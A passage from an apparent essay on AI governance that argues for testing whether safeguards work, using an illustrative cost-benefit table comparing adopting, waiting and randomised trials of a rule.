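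Casper and colleagues also focus mainly on evidence about risks rather than evidence about whether safeguards work. A government could prove that AI helps people make weapons and still choose an ineffective safeguard. For some tests, the EU Code requires developers to compare results with and without a safeguard. None of the 15 policies explicitly requires this, and adding such a requirement would be useful.

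Some invented numbers show what a government can gain by testing a rule while using it. Suppose a rule costs companies €10 million a year. There is a 30% chance that it prevents €50 million of harm a year and a 70% chance that it prevents nothing. If the government adopts it without testing, the expected gain is 0.3 × 50 − 10, or €5 million a year. If a two-year study could show whether the rule works, the government could keep it only if it did, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 40, or €12 million a year. Ignoring the cost of the study, the results over ten years are:

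| Policy | Years 1–2 | Years 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule for everyone and never test it | €10 million | €40 million | €50 million |
| Wait two years for a study elsewhere | €0 | €96 million | €96 million |
| Apply it to a random half of companies, then decide | €5 million | €96 million | €101 million |

Waiting looks almost as good as testing only because someone else tries the rule in the meantime. If every government waits, there will be no results to study. Testing requires a government that is willing to treat similar companies differently for two years and to repeal a rule that fails. Kolt's hypothetical bounty trial would require the same willingness.

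A two-year study of the rarest disasters would find nothing, so the government cannot get the €12 million a year and must choose between €5 million and zero. Demanding proof from real disasters would then mean rejecting the rule, however likely it is to work. The government has to use laboratory tests where it can and judgement for the rest. It can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a measure that is cheap and easy to reverse, such as incident reporting, than for a ban on releasing a model.
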